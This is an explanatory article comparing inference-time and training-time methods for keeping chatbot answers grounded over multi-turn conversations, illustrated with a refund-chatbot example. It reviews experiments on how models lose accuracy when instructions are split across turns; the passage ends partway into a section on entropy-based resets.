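# Keeping chatbot answers grounded over many turns: inference-time and training-time methods compared

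## Grounded answers in conversation and where they can be enforced

A chatbot's answer is grounded when the source it should rely on supports it. That source may be a document the operator supplies, a web page the answer cites, the user's own words, or well-established knowledge. A hallucination is a statement the chatbot presents as fact without such support. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude hallucinate even in single answers. In a conversation, they can also lose track of what the user asked for several messages ago and build on their own earlier mistakes. To address these problems, researchers have tried inference-time methods, which act while the model answers and leave it unchanged, and training-time methods, which change the model before anyone uses it.

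### How a chat model produces a reply

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the sequence so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product with one factor per token:

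P(reply | context) = P(token 1 | context) × P(token 2 | context, token 1) × …

The context is everything the model reads before it replies: the operator's instructions, any documents, and the conversation so far. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, shows how the conversation gets in there. A piece of code called a chat template wraps each message in markers for its role (system, user or assistant), joins the messages into one flat sequence and ends with a marker that opens a new assistant message. If a turn is one user message and the model's reply to it, then the reply in turn k, in the notation of *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* (2025) put into words, is

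reply k = model(message 1, reply 1, message 2, reply 2, …, message k)

Only the role markers in this expression distinguish the model's own text from text that anyone else supplied. In one of Lambert's examples, a user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting, the assistant answers six, and the user asks whether it is sure. The model then computes its next reply from text that includes its earlier answer, "six".

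Earlier replies thus work as evidence for later ones, whether or not they are reliable. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, call the harmful form of this "context pollution". In one real conversation they examined, a user asked for clustering code based on UMAP, a technique for simplifying data with many dimensions, and three turns later asked for a similar technique, t-SNE, instead. The model carried a distance setting over from the old code into the new, where it was a bug, but wrote correct code without the old reply in its context. However, response quality dropped substantially when they deleted the whole history.

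In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) often saw models repeat the same wrong citations across turns, as error rates rose in three of their four subject areas. Models also do worse in conversation for reasons other than bad citations. Huang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 15 models all lost substantial accuracy when given a task piece by piece.

### A refund conversation

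Suppose an online shop puts its refund policy into the context of a customer-service chatbot. Under the policy, customers may return sealed goods within 30 days of delivery and choose between a card refund and store credit on the returns form. The policy contains nothing about how long a refund takes to arrive.

A customer tells a chatbot that her headphones came 20 days ago, that the box is still sealed and that she wants the money back on her card. She asks whether she can return them, and the chatbot says yes, because the policy allows returns within 30 days. In turn 2 she asks how long the refund will take, and the chatbot says five business days. In turn 3 she asks what to do next, and it explains how to fill in the form for store credit. In turn 4 she says she plans to post the parcel tomorrow and asks whether she will have the money before her rent is due in two weeks. The chatbot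 says yes, because refunds take five business days.

The reply in turn 2 adds a detail that is not in the policy. Phrases like "five business days" are common in refund policies, so the model is likely to generate this one whether or not the shop's policy contains it.

Turn 3 fails in a different way because the reply misses the user's intent, which is what she wants done, including conditions she stated in earlier turns. She said in turn 1 that she wanted money on the card, but the reply is about store credit. The policy may fully support every sentence of that reply, so a checker that compared it only with the policy would accept it.

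Turn 4 repeats the error from turn 2 and makes it more harmful, since the customer now plans her rent around it. A checker that accepts anything in the context as evidence could miss this error too, because it will find "five business days" in the chatbot's own earlier answer.

Even the correct answer in turn 1 needed two sources, the policy for the 30 days and the customer for the 20 days. If she had asked what a business day is, the model could have answered from a third source, the knowledge it picked up in training. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction, calling output that is inconsistent with the input an intrinsic hallucination and output that is inconsistent with the training data an extrinsic one. Extrinsic hallucinations are hard to test for because outsiders can rarely search a model's training data. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in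 because they assume most developers train on it. Fan and colleagues share the general definition but object to the stand-in, because a model may have learned something from another source and can contradict a Wikipedia article without contradicting its training data. They make the model cite sources and then check the citations.

Groundedness is not the same as truth. The answer in turn 1 is grounded but false if the shop cut the window to 14 days last week and forgot to update the document, or if the customer miscounted her 20 days. If refunds from this shop do take five business days, the answer in turn 2 is true but still a hallucination. In an example from Bang and colleagues, a document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, the user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. Under their definition, that answer is a hallucination even though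 it is true. A model whose training data ended in 2023 is out of date, but not hallucinating, if it names Tokyo as the latest host.

Some researchers instead count any factual error as a hallucination, and as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out, the choice of definition shapes what a benchmark measures. The outdated 30-day answer, for example, would pass a test of grounding but fail a test of truth. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) handles this by scoring models separately on learned knowledge, search and grounding in a supplied text, though it also averages those scores and one for images into a single headline number. A gain on one of these scores is weak evidence of a gain on another.

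### Remedies that act while the model answers

Retrieval means fetching documents or web pages and putting them in the context. Before turn 2, a search of the shop's help pages might have found the real processing time. It would not have helped at turn 3, where the model already had the information it needed. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a survey of 116 works, divides retrieval into three decisions: which evidence to seek, which source to trust, and which passages to use. A mistake in any of these decisions can produce the same wrong answer. To tell these mistakes apart, an experimenter can give the model a verified passage, replace it with a plausible false one, or move it elsewhere in the prompt.

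Prompting adds instructions to the context. The shop could tell the model to answer only from the policy and to admit when the policy has no answer. If the model obeyed that instruction in turn 2, this would be abstention, which means declining to answer because the information is lacking. Deferral means waiting to answer until the user has supplied what is missing. If the customer had left out the delivery date, the chatbot should have asked for it before answering. *Found in Conversation* (2026) tests two ways to get deferral without training. One is a rule in the system prompt. The other is a judge, a separate model call that decides at every turn whether the conversation contains enough information to attempt an answer.

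A system can also rewrite the conversation before the model reads it. Before turn 4, it might merge the customer's messages into one request (sealed headphones, delivered 20 days ago, money back on the card, posting tomorrow, needed within two weeks) and leave out the chatbot's replies. This puts her wish for money back next to her question and removes the five days the chatbot invented, but it also removes anything useful the chatbot told her, such as a correct returns address.

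Decoding is the step that picks a token from the probabilities, and some methods intervene there. Context-aware decoding runs the model with the policy in the context and again without it, and favours the tokens that the policy makes more likely. In the general form that Huang gives for such methods, the score of a candidate token w is

score(w) = a · log P_with(w) − b · log P_without(w)

Suppose that in turn 1 the model gives "30" a probability of 0.5 and "14" a probability of 0.4 with the policy, and 0.2 and 0.6 without it. With a = 2 and b = 1, the odds of "30" against "14" rise from 1.25:1 to about 4.7:1. However, the method amplifies whatever the passage contains, including errors. If the passage has a wrong date, as Huang warns, the method may boost that date, making the answer better grounded but less true. In turn 2, where the policy has no figure, there is little to amplify.

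Checking works on a finished draft. The system splits the draft into claims (single checkable statements), looks for support for each, and removes or rewrites the ones that have none. "Five business days" would fail this check in turn 2, which would also improve the answer in turn 4 because the figure would never have entered the conversation. I therefore expect an early check to help more in a long conversation than a late one.

 

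A check's quality depends on the source of its evidence. A model that verifies its own draft relies on the same learned knowledge it used to write the draft, and Huang notes that even a well-supported edit can change what the draft was meant to do. The survey also covers many methods that alter the model's internal activations during generation. These methods require access to the model's internals, not just its text.

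### Remedies that change the model beforehand

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that developers set during training. Developers first pretrain the model on a huge body of text, then post-train it to answer questions. Lambert lists three post-training methods: supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Any of them can update all the weights or only an adapter, a small set of added weights trained while the rest of the model stays fixed. LoRA, a common type of adapter, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix, which reduces the memory that training needs.

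Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows the model example replies and raises the probability of each of their tokens, given the text before it. For turn 2, a developer would write a reply explaining that the policy gives no processing time, and train on many examples like it. Training doesn't raise the probability of the user's messages, so the model learns to produce replies rather than questions. Lambert describes a choice between training on only the final reply in a conversation and training on every assistant reply. If the training set contained the refund conversation with only its last reply corrected, training on every reply would also teach the model to give the invented five days.

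Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same context, one better and one worse. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model that predicts which reply people prefer, and then train the chatbot to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the chatbot on the pairs directly, with the loss

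loss = −log σ(β · [log(P(better) / P_ref(better)) − log(P(worse) / P_ref(worse))])

where P_ref is the probability under the model before this training, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β governs the trade-off between fitting the pairs and staying close to the old model. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) illustrates how to get such pairs from conversations: the better reply is the correct answer to the single-turn version of the task, placed after the multi-turn history, and the worse one is the model's own mistake. DPO has a known weakness. The loss rewards only the gap between the two replies, so both can become less likely as long as the worse one falls further, and the lost probability may go to replies that are in neither column. A model trained away from "five business days" could end up with "about a week".

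In reinforcement learning (RL) the model writes its own replies during training, a scorer rates them, and the update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Each such reply, or whole conversation, is a rollout. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples a group of G replies to one prompt and compares each reward r with the rest of the group:

advantage of reply i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

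The group average replaces the separate value model that older algorithms had to train alongside the chatbot. Suppose one of four replies to turn 2 admits that the policy has no figure and scores 1, while the other three invent a figure and score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the honest reply gets an advantage of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58 each. If all four invent a figure, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all replies succeed or nearly all fail. Some researchers drop the division for that reason, though Lambert notes that a rare success on a hard prompt may be the signal worth keeping.

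In its basic form, GRPO gives every token in a reply the same advantage, so one invented figure counts against the correct sentences around it. Over a whole conversation, it becomes hard to tell which turn was at fault. The scorer also only approximates what the developer wants. If it only penalizes unsupported claims, a reply that makes no claims gets the top score.

The literature compares inference-time methods, supervised post-training and RL. Calling this "post-training versus RL" is misleading because RL is itself a form of post-training. Preference training can belong to either of the last two groups, since RLHF uses RL, while DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs and generates no rollouts.

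Published surveys classify these methods differently. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, sort remedies into data, training and inference, and place retrieval under data, although retrieval usually happens while the model answers. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) groups in-context learning, which changes no weights, with fine-tuning and RL as "model-centric", and puts retrieval and memory under external integration. Sorting by whether the answering model's weights change is simpler, but it doesn't show how much preparation a method needs. A fact checker that took months to train still counts as an inference-time method when it screens replies to customers, and it becomes part of RL when it scores rollouts. Huang therefore grades methods by preparation, from using existing components as they are, through calibrating on examples and training an auxiliary model, to updating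 the main model.

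## The split-instruction experiment that measured the multi-turn loss

*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse models perform when a request is spread over several turns. The researchers built about 600 tasks in two forms, one with everything in a single message and one with a piece per turn, and ran 15 models on both. They first posted the work in May 2025, so the models are from that year or earlier. The code is on Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* page, and other researchers have since run versions of the test on newer models.

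### From one instruction to a conversation

Laban and colleagues split instructions from existing single-turn benchmarks into "shards", short messages that each carry one piece of information. The first shard always states the goal, and the rest have to make sense in any order. One maths problem asks how long Jay needs to get 60 snowballs if he can build 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. Its first shard asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The other four add that the fight is with his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

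The researchers used a language model to draft the splits. To check that no information had been lost, they ran each task ten times with the original wording, ten times with the shards as a list and ten times with the list shuffled. They dropped any instruction where either list scored below 80% of the original. Two researchers then reviewed each remaining set of shards by hand.

GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It sees all the shards and everything said so far, and at each turn it reveals at most one shard, lightly reworded to fit the conversation. If the assistant asks how fast the snowballs melt, for example, the simulated user can reply with the shard that gives the rate. Nobody tells the assistant that more information is coming. Another call to GPT-4o-mini sorts each assistant reply into one of seven types, such as a clarifying question, a refusal or an answer attempt, and the system scores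 every attempt. The conversation ends when an attempt is correct or the shards run out. The assistant keeps its best score, so it gets several tries where the single-turn model gets one.

The full condition gives the model the original instruction, and the sharded condition gives it one piece per turn. A drop between them could come from either the turns or the rewording. The concatenated condition separates these explanations by giving the model all the shards as a bullet list in one message, which keeps the new wording but removes the turns. In a spoken version of the test in *SCB* (2026), GPT-4o Realtime scored 70.0% in the full condition, 81.6% in the concatenated one and 76.6% in the sharded one. Without the concatenated condition, conversation would seem to raise the score by 6.6 points, but it lowered the score by 5 points when the wording stayed the same.

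### Average performance, aptitude and unreliability

Because models choose tokens with some randomness, Laban and colleagues simulated every conversation ten times. From the scores S_1 to S_N for one instruction, each between 0 and 100, they computed

average performance P = (S_1 + … + S_N) / N

aptitude A = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability U = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Suppose ten runs score 80, 20, 90, 60, 40, 90, 70, 20, 50 and 80, for an average of 60. The two best runs each scored 90 and the two worst each scored 20, so aptitude is 90 and unreliability is 70. A model that scored 60 every time would have the same average, an aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of 0.

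These measures are coarse for the four of the experiment's six tasks in which answers are scored only as right or wrong. With ten runs scored 0 or 100, any instruction that the model solves between two and eight times gets an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. If a model's success on an instruction fell from ten runs in ten to two in ten, its aptitude would not change. A small loss of aptitude therefore means that the model can still do the task, though it may do so only rarely.

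### What the models lost

The six tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving primary-school maths problems, captioning tables, and summarizing about 20 documents with citations. The 15 models ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Generating more than 200,000 conversations with them cost about $5,000.

Averaged over tasks and models, scores were 39% lower in the sharded condition than in the full condition, in relative terms. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 96.6 to 72.6 on Python and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries, keeping 75% and 49% of its full-condition scores. Scores fell in 87 of the 88 combinations of model and task. The exception was Cohere's Command A on table captions, which went from 27.7 to 27.9. In the concatenated condition, models kept 95.1% of their full-condition performance, so rewording explains little of the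 loss.

Strong models lost about as large a share of their performance as weak ones. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out intermediate steps before answering, did no better than the rest.

Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the 90th percentile score fell from 83 to 71 and the 10th percentile score from 70 to 20. Users of the sharded version could still get a good result, but they were much more likely to get a bad one.

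Giving one fact per message is an extreme way to talk, so Laban and colleagues also split 31 instructions into two to eight shards and ran them on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Two shards were enough to cause a large loss of reliability. They concluded that adding more shards matters little, which fits GPT-4o-mini better than GPT-4o, whose unreliability rose from 19 with the whole instruction to 49 with two shards and 71 with eight.

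### Why models get lost

Laban and colleagues looked for causes in the logs. On Python and maths, the two tasks where models varied in when they first tried to answer, conversations averaged 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the turns and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. They argue that a model that answers early has to guess the missing details, then keeps its guesses when the user supplies the real ones. Part of this gap may be an artefact, because a correct attempt ends the conversation. If progress is counted in turns actually held, a first attempt that succeeds always falls in the last group.

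Answers also got longer as conversations went on. Final attempts were 20 to 300% longer than single-turn answers, and even correct Python programs were 27% longer. This would happen if models patched their earlier attempts instead of starting again. Longer replies were associated with lower scores on five of the six tasks, possibly because they contain more assumptions.

In the summary task, the user provides new documents at every turn and the model has to cite them in its summary, so the citations give evidence of which turns it uses. In summaries written at turn 8, 20% of citations went to documents from turn 8 and 13% to documents from turn 1, but only 8% each to those from turns 2 and 3.

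These findings are all correlations. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, directly tested models' reliance on their earlier replies. In finished sharded conversations from five models, they replaced every assistant reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final reply again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7. Splitting the instructions had lowered the five models' scores by about 19 points on average, so removing their earlier replies recovered only about a seventh of the loss.

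That small average combines large gains and large losses. On the tasks with right and wrong answers, the edit turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Scores rose 22 points on tool calls and fell 13 on Python, presumably because programming requires the earlier code more often. Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone wrong. At least one replacement improved the result in 64% of them, but a reply's recency hardly predicted whether replacing it would help. Simply deleting old replies is therefore a poor general remedy, although some of them do harm the result.

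Spreading a task over several turns isn't enough to cause the loss. Laban and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translate a German document two sentences at a time, and neither did worse than with the whole document at once. Each turn was a complete small task, and later messages didn't change the earlier translations. The loss appears when later messages change the whole answer. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the loss to models misreading user intent.

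### Lower temperature, a recap and repetition

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. Lowering it from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 in the full condition. In the sharded condition, with the simulated user still at 1, GPT-4o's unreliability fell only from 41.0 to 31.8, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 49.8 to 51.0. When the simulated user's temperature was also set to 0, both models' unreliability was still about 30. Hosted models are not perfectly deterministic even at temperature 0, and one different word in an early turn can change everything after it.

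GPT-4o's average on four tasks rose from 59.1 to 60.2 when the system prompt included an extra sentence warning that the user might not give all the information at once and that the model could ask for clarification.

Repeating the user's messages helped more. In the recap condition, the user ends a failed conversation by saying the earlier answers were wrong, listing all the shards and asking for another try. In the "snowball" condition, every new message repeats all the earlier shards. The table gives average scores on Python, database queries, maths and tool calls.

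| Model | Full | Concatenated | Sharded | Recap at the end | Repetition at every turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

The recap closed about half of the gap between sharded and full instructions for GPT-4o, and repetition closed 18%. For GPT-4o-mini, they closed 44% and 31%. The recap figures overstate how well the method would work in practice, because a real system isn't told which message is the last or that its answer was wrong.

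These results also suggest how much damage a failed conversation does. GPT-4o failed in about 41% of sharded conversations, and the recap fixed about 43% of those failures. When given the same list in a fresh conversation, GPT-4o fails only 9% of the time. Even if all of those failures fell on tasks GPT-4o had already failed, a fresh start would have fixed about 78% of the failed conversations. This supports Laban and colleagues' advice that users ask the model to consolidate everything said so far and take the result to a new conversation.

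They concluded that having the surrounding software repeat information is not enough and that the models themselves need to handle conversation better. *Found in Conversation* later closed much of the gap through training.

### Newer models

The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports a re-test by Laban's team in early 2026. The average loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python.

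In a study dated September 2026, Li and colleagues reran all six tasks at temperature 0, capped replies at 1,000 tokens and scored only the last answer. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4. GPT-4o lost 19.3 points in the same set-up but about 28 in the original experiment, so part of the apparent progress since 2025 comes from differences between the tests.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, adapted 414 of the instructions from four of the tasks. Across eight models, half of them open and some of those small, accuracy fell from 91.7% when the instruction was given in a single turn to 55.4% when it was split across turns. The four newest commercial models had these accuracies, in percent, with single-turn first and split second.

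| Model | Maths | Python | Database queries | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95 → 77 | 96 → 93 | 94 → 43 | 87 → 41 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97 → 73 | 99 → 99 | 99 → 42 | 98 → 38 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98 → 56 | 98 → 95 | 93 → 36 | 94 → 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95 → 65 | 97 → 88 | 94 → 42 | 95 → 51 |

The loss on Python has nearly disappeared, but the losses on database queries and tool calls have not shrunk. Averaged over the four tasks, these models scored 61% when the instruction was split, barely above the 59% that GPT-4o scored in the original experiment. Chen and colleagues scored only the final reply, which is stricter than counting the best attempt.

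On the database task, five of the eight models scored 42 or 43%, as did GPT-4o in the original experiment. These models differ widely in strength, so I suspect the way the test presents the task affects their scores more than their ability does. But extra training raised the score of one of the models, Gemma 4, from 42% to 64%, so this isn't a hard limit.

### A user who never changes his mind

The simulated user sticks to the point, rarely objects to a wrong answer, and has given all the necessary information by the end. People are less orderly, and in one experiment those who had a complete instruction in front of them passed on all of it in only 34% of chats. Laban and colleagues, who cite that experiment, therefore believe that their own test underestimates the loss in real use.

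*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with 1,000 real conversations and found that the simulated ones tend to miss the friction that people introduce, which could make test results too optimistic. In *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), to which Laban contributed, a model trained to imitate users varied its wording more than GPT-4o did in the same role, and assistants scored lower with it. But *SimulatorArena* (2025) found that simulated users can be an effective and cheap substitute for people. A real user can also notice a wrong answer and say so, which the simulated one seldom does. Without running the same tasks with people, it's hard to know whether the simulated user makes the measured loss too small or too large.

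Chen and colleagues did test one kind of friction. In some conversations, the user proposed a change and then rejected it, as if the customer in the refund example had considered store credit but kept the refund on her card. This left the task unchanged, but accuracy fell by a further 8.1 points, and more than half of the new errors contained the rejected proposal. When the user accepted the change, accuracy fell by 5.6 points.

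Even two clarifying questions that changed nothing lowered scores by 4.4 points on average and undid much of the progress on Python. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 88% to 58% and Gemini 3.7 Flash from 99% to 68%, although GPT-5.6 Luna only fell from 93% to 92%. The newest models' good results on Python thus depend partly on the user only supplying requirements.

### Questions about facts

The 39% figure is weak evidence about hallucination because most of the six tasks test whether a model can combine requirements rather than whether it gets facts right. A model that writes the wrong database query has misread the request but hasn't necessarily stated anything false about the world.

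In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) applied the same design to 750 factual questions that require combining several facts. They ran ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, and scored each answer by its word overlap with the correct one. Without retrieval, splitting the question lowered the score by 17%, from 23.0 to 19.0. With retrieval before every reply, using all the user's messages so far as the search query, the average loss was 11.7%. Unreliability rose by 47%, and aptitude fell by only 1.9 points.

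Unlike in the original experiment, the whole average loss of 5.1 points with retrieval already appeared in the concatenated condition, where the model got the reworded pieces in a single message. This happened because the new wording made some search methods find worse passages. Spreading the pieces over turns caused no further loss on average. Each turn brings another search and another chance to answer but also makes the evidence harder to combine, and these effects seem to cancel out. When Handa and Azad compared only cases in which both versions had found all the necessary passages, the split version still scored 11.6 points lower.

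Recaps and repetition also worked better here than in the original experiment for some systems. They fully restored single-turn performance with search methods that first use a language model to pick out names or keywords from the query, and recovered part of the loss with the others. In these systems, the repeated messages reach both the search engine and the model, so repetition can improve the evidence as well as remind the model of the question.

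## Rewriting the conversation before the model answers

Laban and colleagues advise users to collect their requirements from a failed conversation and paste them into a new one. Software can do the same before every reply. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Geng Liu and colleagues add a model call, the Mediator, between the user and the assistant. It rewrites the conversation so far as one complete request, and the assistant answers that request without seeing the conversation.

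### The Refiner and the Mediator

The Mediator follows rules that another model call, the Refiner, writes in advance. For each example task, the Refiner reads a multi-turn conversation in which the assistant failed and the single-turn instruction with which it succeeded. It then writes a short list of rules for turning conversations like these into single-turn instructions. The rules came from five examples per task, which the researchers excluded from the test. No model's weights change. The researchers expect real chat logs to contain similar pairs because people often rephrase a request until it works.

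Under one sample set of rules, for maths problems, the Mediator must collect every number and relationship from the user's messages and ignore the assistant's replies. The request it writes should start with the initial conditions, continue in chronological or logical order and end with the user's question. Other rules require it to replace vague phrases with precise ones, such as "go up based on" with "proportional", and to delete conversational words such as "oh" and "actually".

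In the refund conversation, such a request would leave out the invented five business days, which can stop that error from spreading. But rewriting doesn't supply missing evidence. The shop's policy still gives no processing time, so the assistant could invent the same figure again.

### Results on the sharded test

The researchers used the four sharded tasks with right-or-wrong answers: Python, database queries, tool calls and maths. They ordered the shards logically, with the problem before its conditions, and ran every conversation five times. Their reliability score is 1 minus the difference between the best and worst of the five runs, averaged over instructions. Since each run scores 0 or 1, this is the share of instructions on which all five runs had the same result, including those where all five failed.

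| Model | Full | Sharded | With Mediator | Reliability, sharded | Reliability, with Mediator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 | 54.2 | 68.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 46.8 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 69.9 |

(The paper prints 92.7 as GPT-5.2's full score, but its four task scores average 91.1.)

The Mediator closed 57 to 62% of the gap between scores with sharded instructions and scores with full instructions. Much of this came from tool calls, where scores rose by 40 to 46 points. On the other three tasks, the average gain was 13 to 19 points, depending on the model. On database queries, all three models still scored only about 65 with the Mediator, compared with more than 92 with full instructions.

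Geng Liu and colleagues did not report results for the simplest alternative, pasting the user's messages into one prompt without the assistant's replies. Laban and colleagues' concatenated condition shows roughly how well that would work. In that condition, GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4 on the same four tasks, about 10 points more than with the Mediator. The two experiments are similar enough to compare because GPT-4o-mini's full and sharded scores differed by about 3 points or less between them. Pasting also needs no extra model call and can't change what the user wrote.

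Earlier results suggest that merging the user's messages and dropping the model's old replies works better than doing either alone. In Li and colleagues' experiment, removing the old replies but leaving the user's messages in separate turns recovered only about a seventh of the loss. Laban and colleagues' recap, which merged the messages but kept the old replies, closed less than half of the gap for GPT-4o-mini, while the same merged messages in a fresh conversation closed nearly all of it. These results don't show that rewording the messages by learned rules adds any further benefit.

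### Summaries and memory

Two other common ways of managing a long conversation did little for GPT-4o-mini. A plain summary raised its average score from 53.6 to 54.7. The summary helped with Python and tool calls but lowered the score on database queries from 52.5 to 44.9 and on maths from 64.9 to 62.0. Mem0, a memory system that stores facts from the conversation and retrieves those that look relevant, raised the average to 56.5.

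Geng Liu and colleagues conclude that remembering facts is different from understanding what the user wants done with them. A simpler possible explanation for the summary result is that summaries leave things out. A database query that lacks one condition is wrong, even if the model interpreted the rest of the request correctly.

Summaries work better when they leave the user's messages intact. In real conversations, Huang and colleagues kept every user message and replaced each assistant reply with a one-sentence summary. A GPT-5 judge often preferred the resulting answers to those written with the full history, although the context was about eight times shorter. Models given the old replies in full tended to rehash them.

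*MT-OSC* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) condenses the conversation in the background, four turns at a time. The prompt includes examples of when to keep the user's text word for word, and a simple rule skips condensation when a conversation is dense with details that come up repeatedly. This cut the history by up to 72% in ten-turn chats, with no statistically significant change in performance. Scores on sharded tool calls rose from 81.1 to 86.8, but accuracy at recalling earlier content fell from 94.2 to 92.2, and ratings for a task that builds on earlier content fell from 8.6 to 7.9 out of 10. The evidence that the method saves context is stronger than the evidence that it fixes the drop in performance over many turns.

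*ACR* (2026) describes a rewriter trained to choose when to intervene and which of several editing operations to apply. The paper reports better results than existing methods with fewer tokens.

### Is misread intent the cause?

*Intent Mismatch* also offers a theory of why models get lost. It splits success into inferring what the user wants and carrying it out:

P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(reply | intent) × P(intent | conversation)

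where the sum runs over everything the user might want. Suppose a customer wants a card refund, and the chatbot reads her correctly half the time and otherwise assumes store credit. If it explains card refunds correctly in 95% of the cases where it has understood her, it succeeds 0.5 × 0.95 = 47.5% of the time. Perfect explanations would raise this only to 50%.

The researchers argue that neither larger models nor better training can close the gap alone. People leave out part of what they mean, so one conversation can fit several intents, and the model assumes the one an average user would have. A larger model predicts the average user better, but it still lacks the information that distinguishes this user. That information has to come from elsewhere, such as the user's past conversations, which the Refiner condenses into rules.

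This holds for early turns, because no model can reliably infer how a customer wants to be refunded if she hasn't said. But by the last turn of a sharded conversation, the user has supplied every fact in the original instruction, and models given those facts as a list kept 95% of their full performance. Even by the paper's own account, the model "usually has access to the raw information". The Mediator's success also suggests that the information is already in the conversation. It reads the same conversation as the assistant would, and rules drawn from five other maths problems don't contain the facts of the current one, such as how fast Jay's snowballs melt.

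The experiment doesn't test individual habits either. Its rules are specific to tasks rather than to people, and the sample rules describe how to lay out a maths problem. The researchers acknowledge that the benchmark's users all behave much alike. It is still unclear whether a profile of how one person speaks would help a chatbot understand that person.

Their evidence about scale is weaker than they suggest. They cite a nearly constant loss of about 60% across models of all sizes, but in Laban and colleagues' data the models kept about 60% of their performance and lost about 40%. Similar losses in one generation of models can't rule out progress in the next, and Chen and colleagues later found almost no loss on Python in the newest commercial models. The models in *Found in Conversation* reached 92 to 100% of their single-turn maths accuracy without any rewriting, which refutes the strong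 form of the claim about training. The researchers who made the claim blame early guessing on training that rewards helpful-looking answers and penalizes evasive ones, and different training could change those incentives.

A weaker version of the theory is still plausible: a model may have all the facts and still misunderstand how they fit together. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested this by asking GPT 5.1 to state the user's current intent after every turn of a maths conversation. It was right 98 to 99% of the time when the user only added facts, and 96 to 98% when the user changed one. After the user moved to a related task, it was right 89% of the time, and after a second move, 82%. The accuracy of its answers followed a similar pattern, at 98% in a single turn, 97% with two added facts and 87% with two changes of task.

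Misread intent is therefore a plausible cause when users switch tasks. The test provides weaker evidence about large losses on sharded instructions, because these conversations added only two facts and GPT 5.1's performance hardly dropped in them.

Tack and colleagues also gave GPT 5.5 a perfect statement of the user's intent at every turn of a database conversation. When the task changed during the conversation, this raised accuracy from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% the model reached in a single turn. This remaining gap conflicts with an assumption behind the formula, that the conversation stops mattering once the intent is known.

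The model's old replies are an obvious possible cause of the rest. In *MAIGO*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the multi-turn loss to models' reliance on their own earlier mistakes. Training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to rely on them less raised its score from 52.8 to 66.1 on the same four sharded tasks. The Mediator can't show which explanation is right because it both spells out the intent and hides the old replies.

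### Resetting when uncertainty jumps

Rewriting before every reply is wasteful if most conversations are going well. Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, rewrite only when the model suddenly becomes less certain. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely to come next:

H = −Σ p(token) · log p(token)

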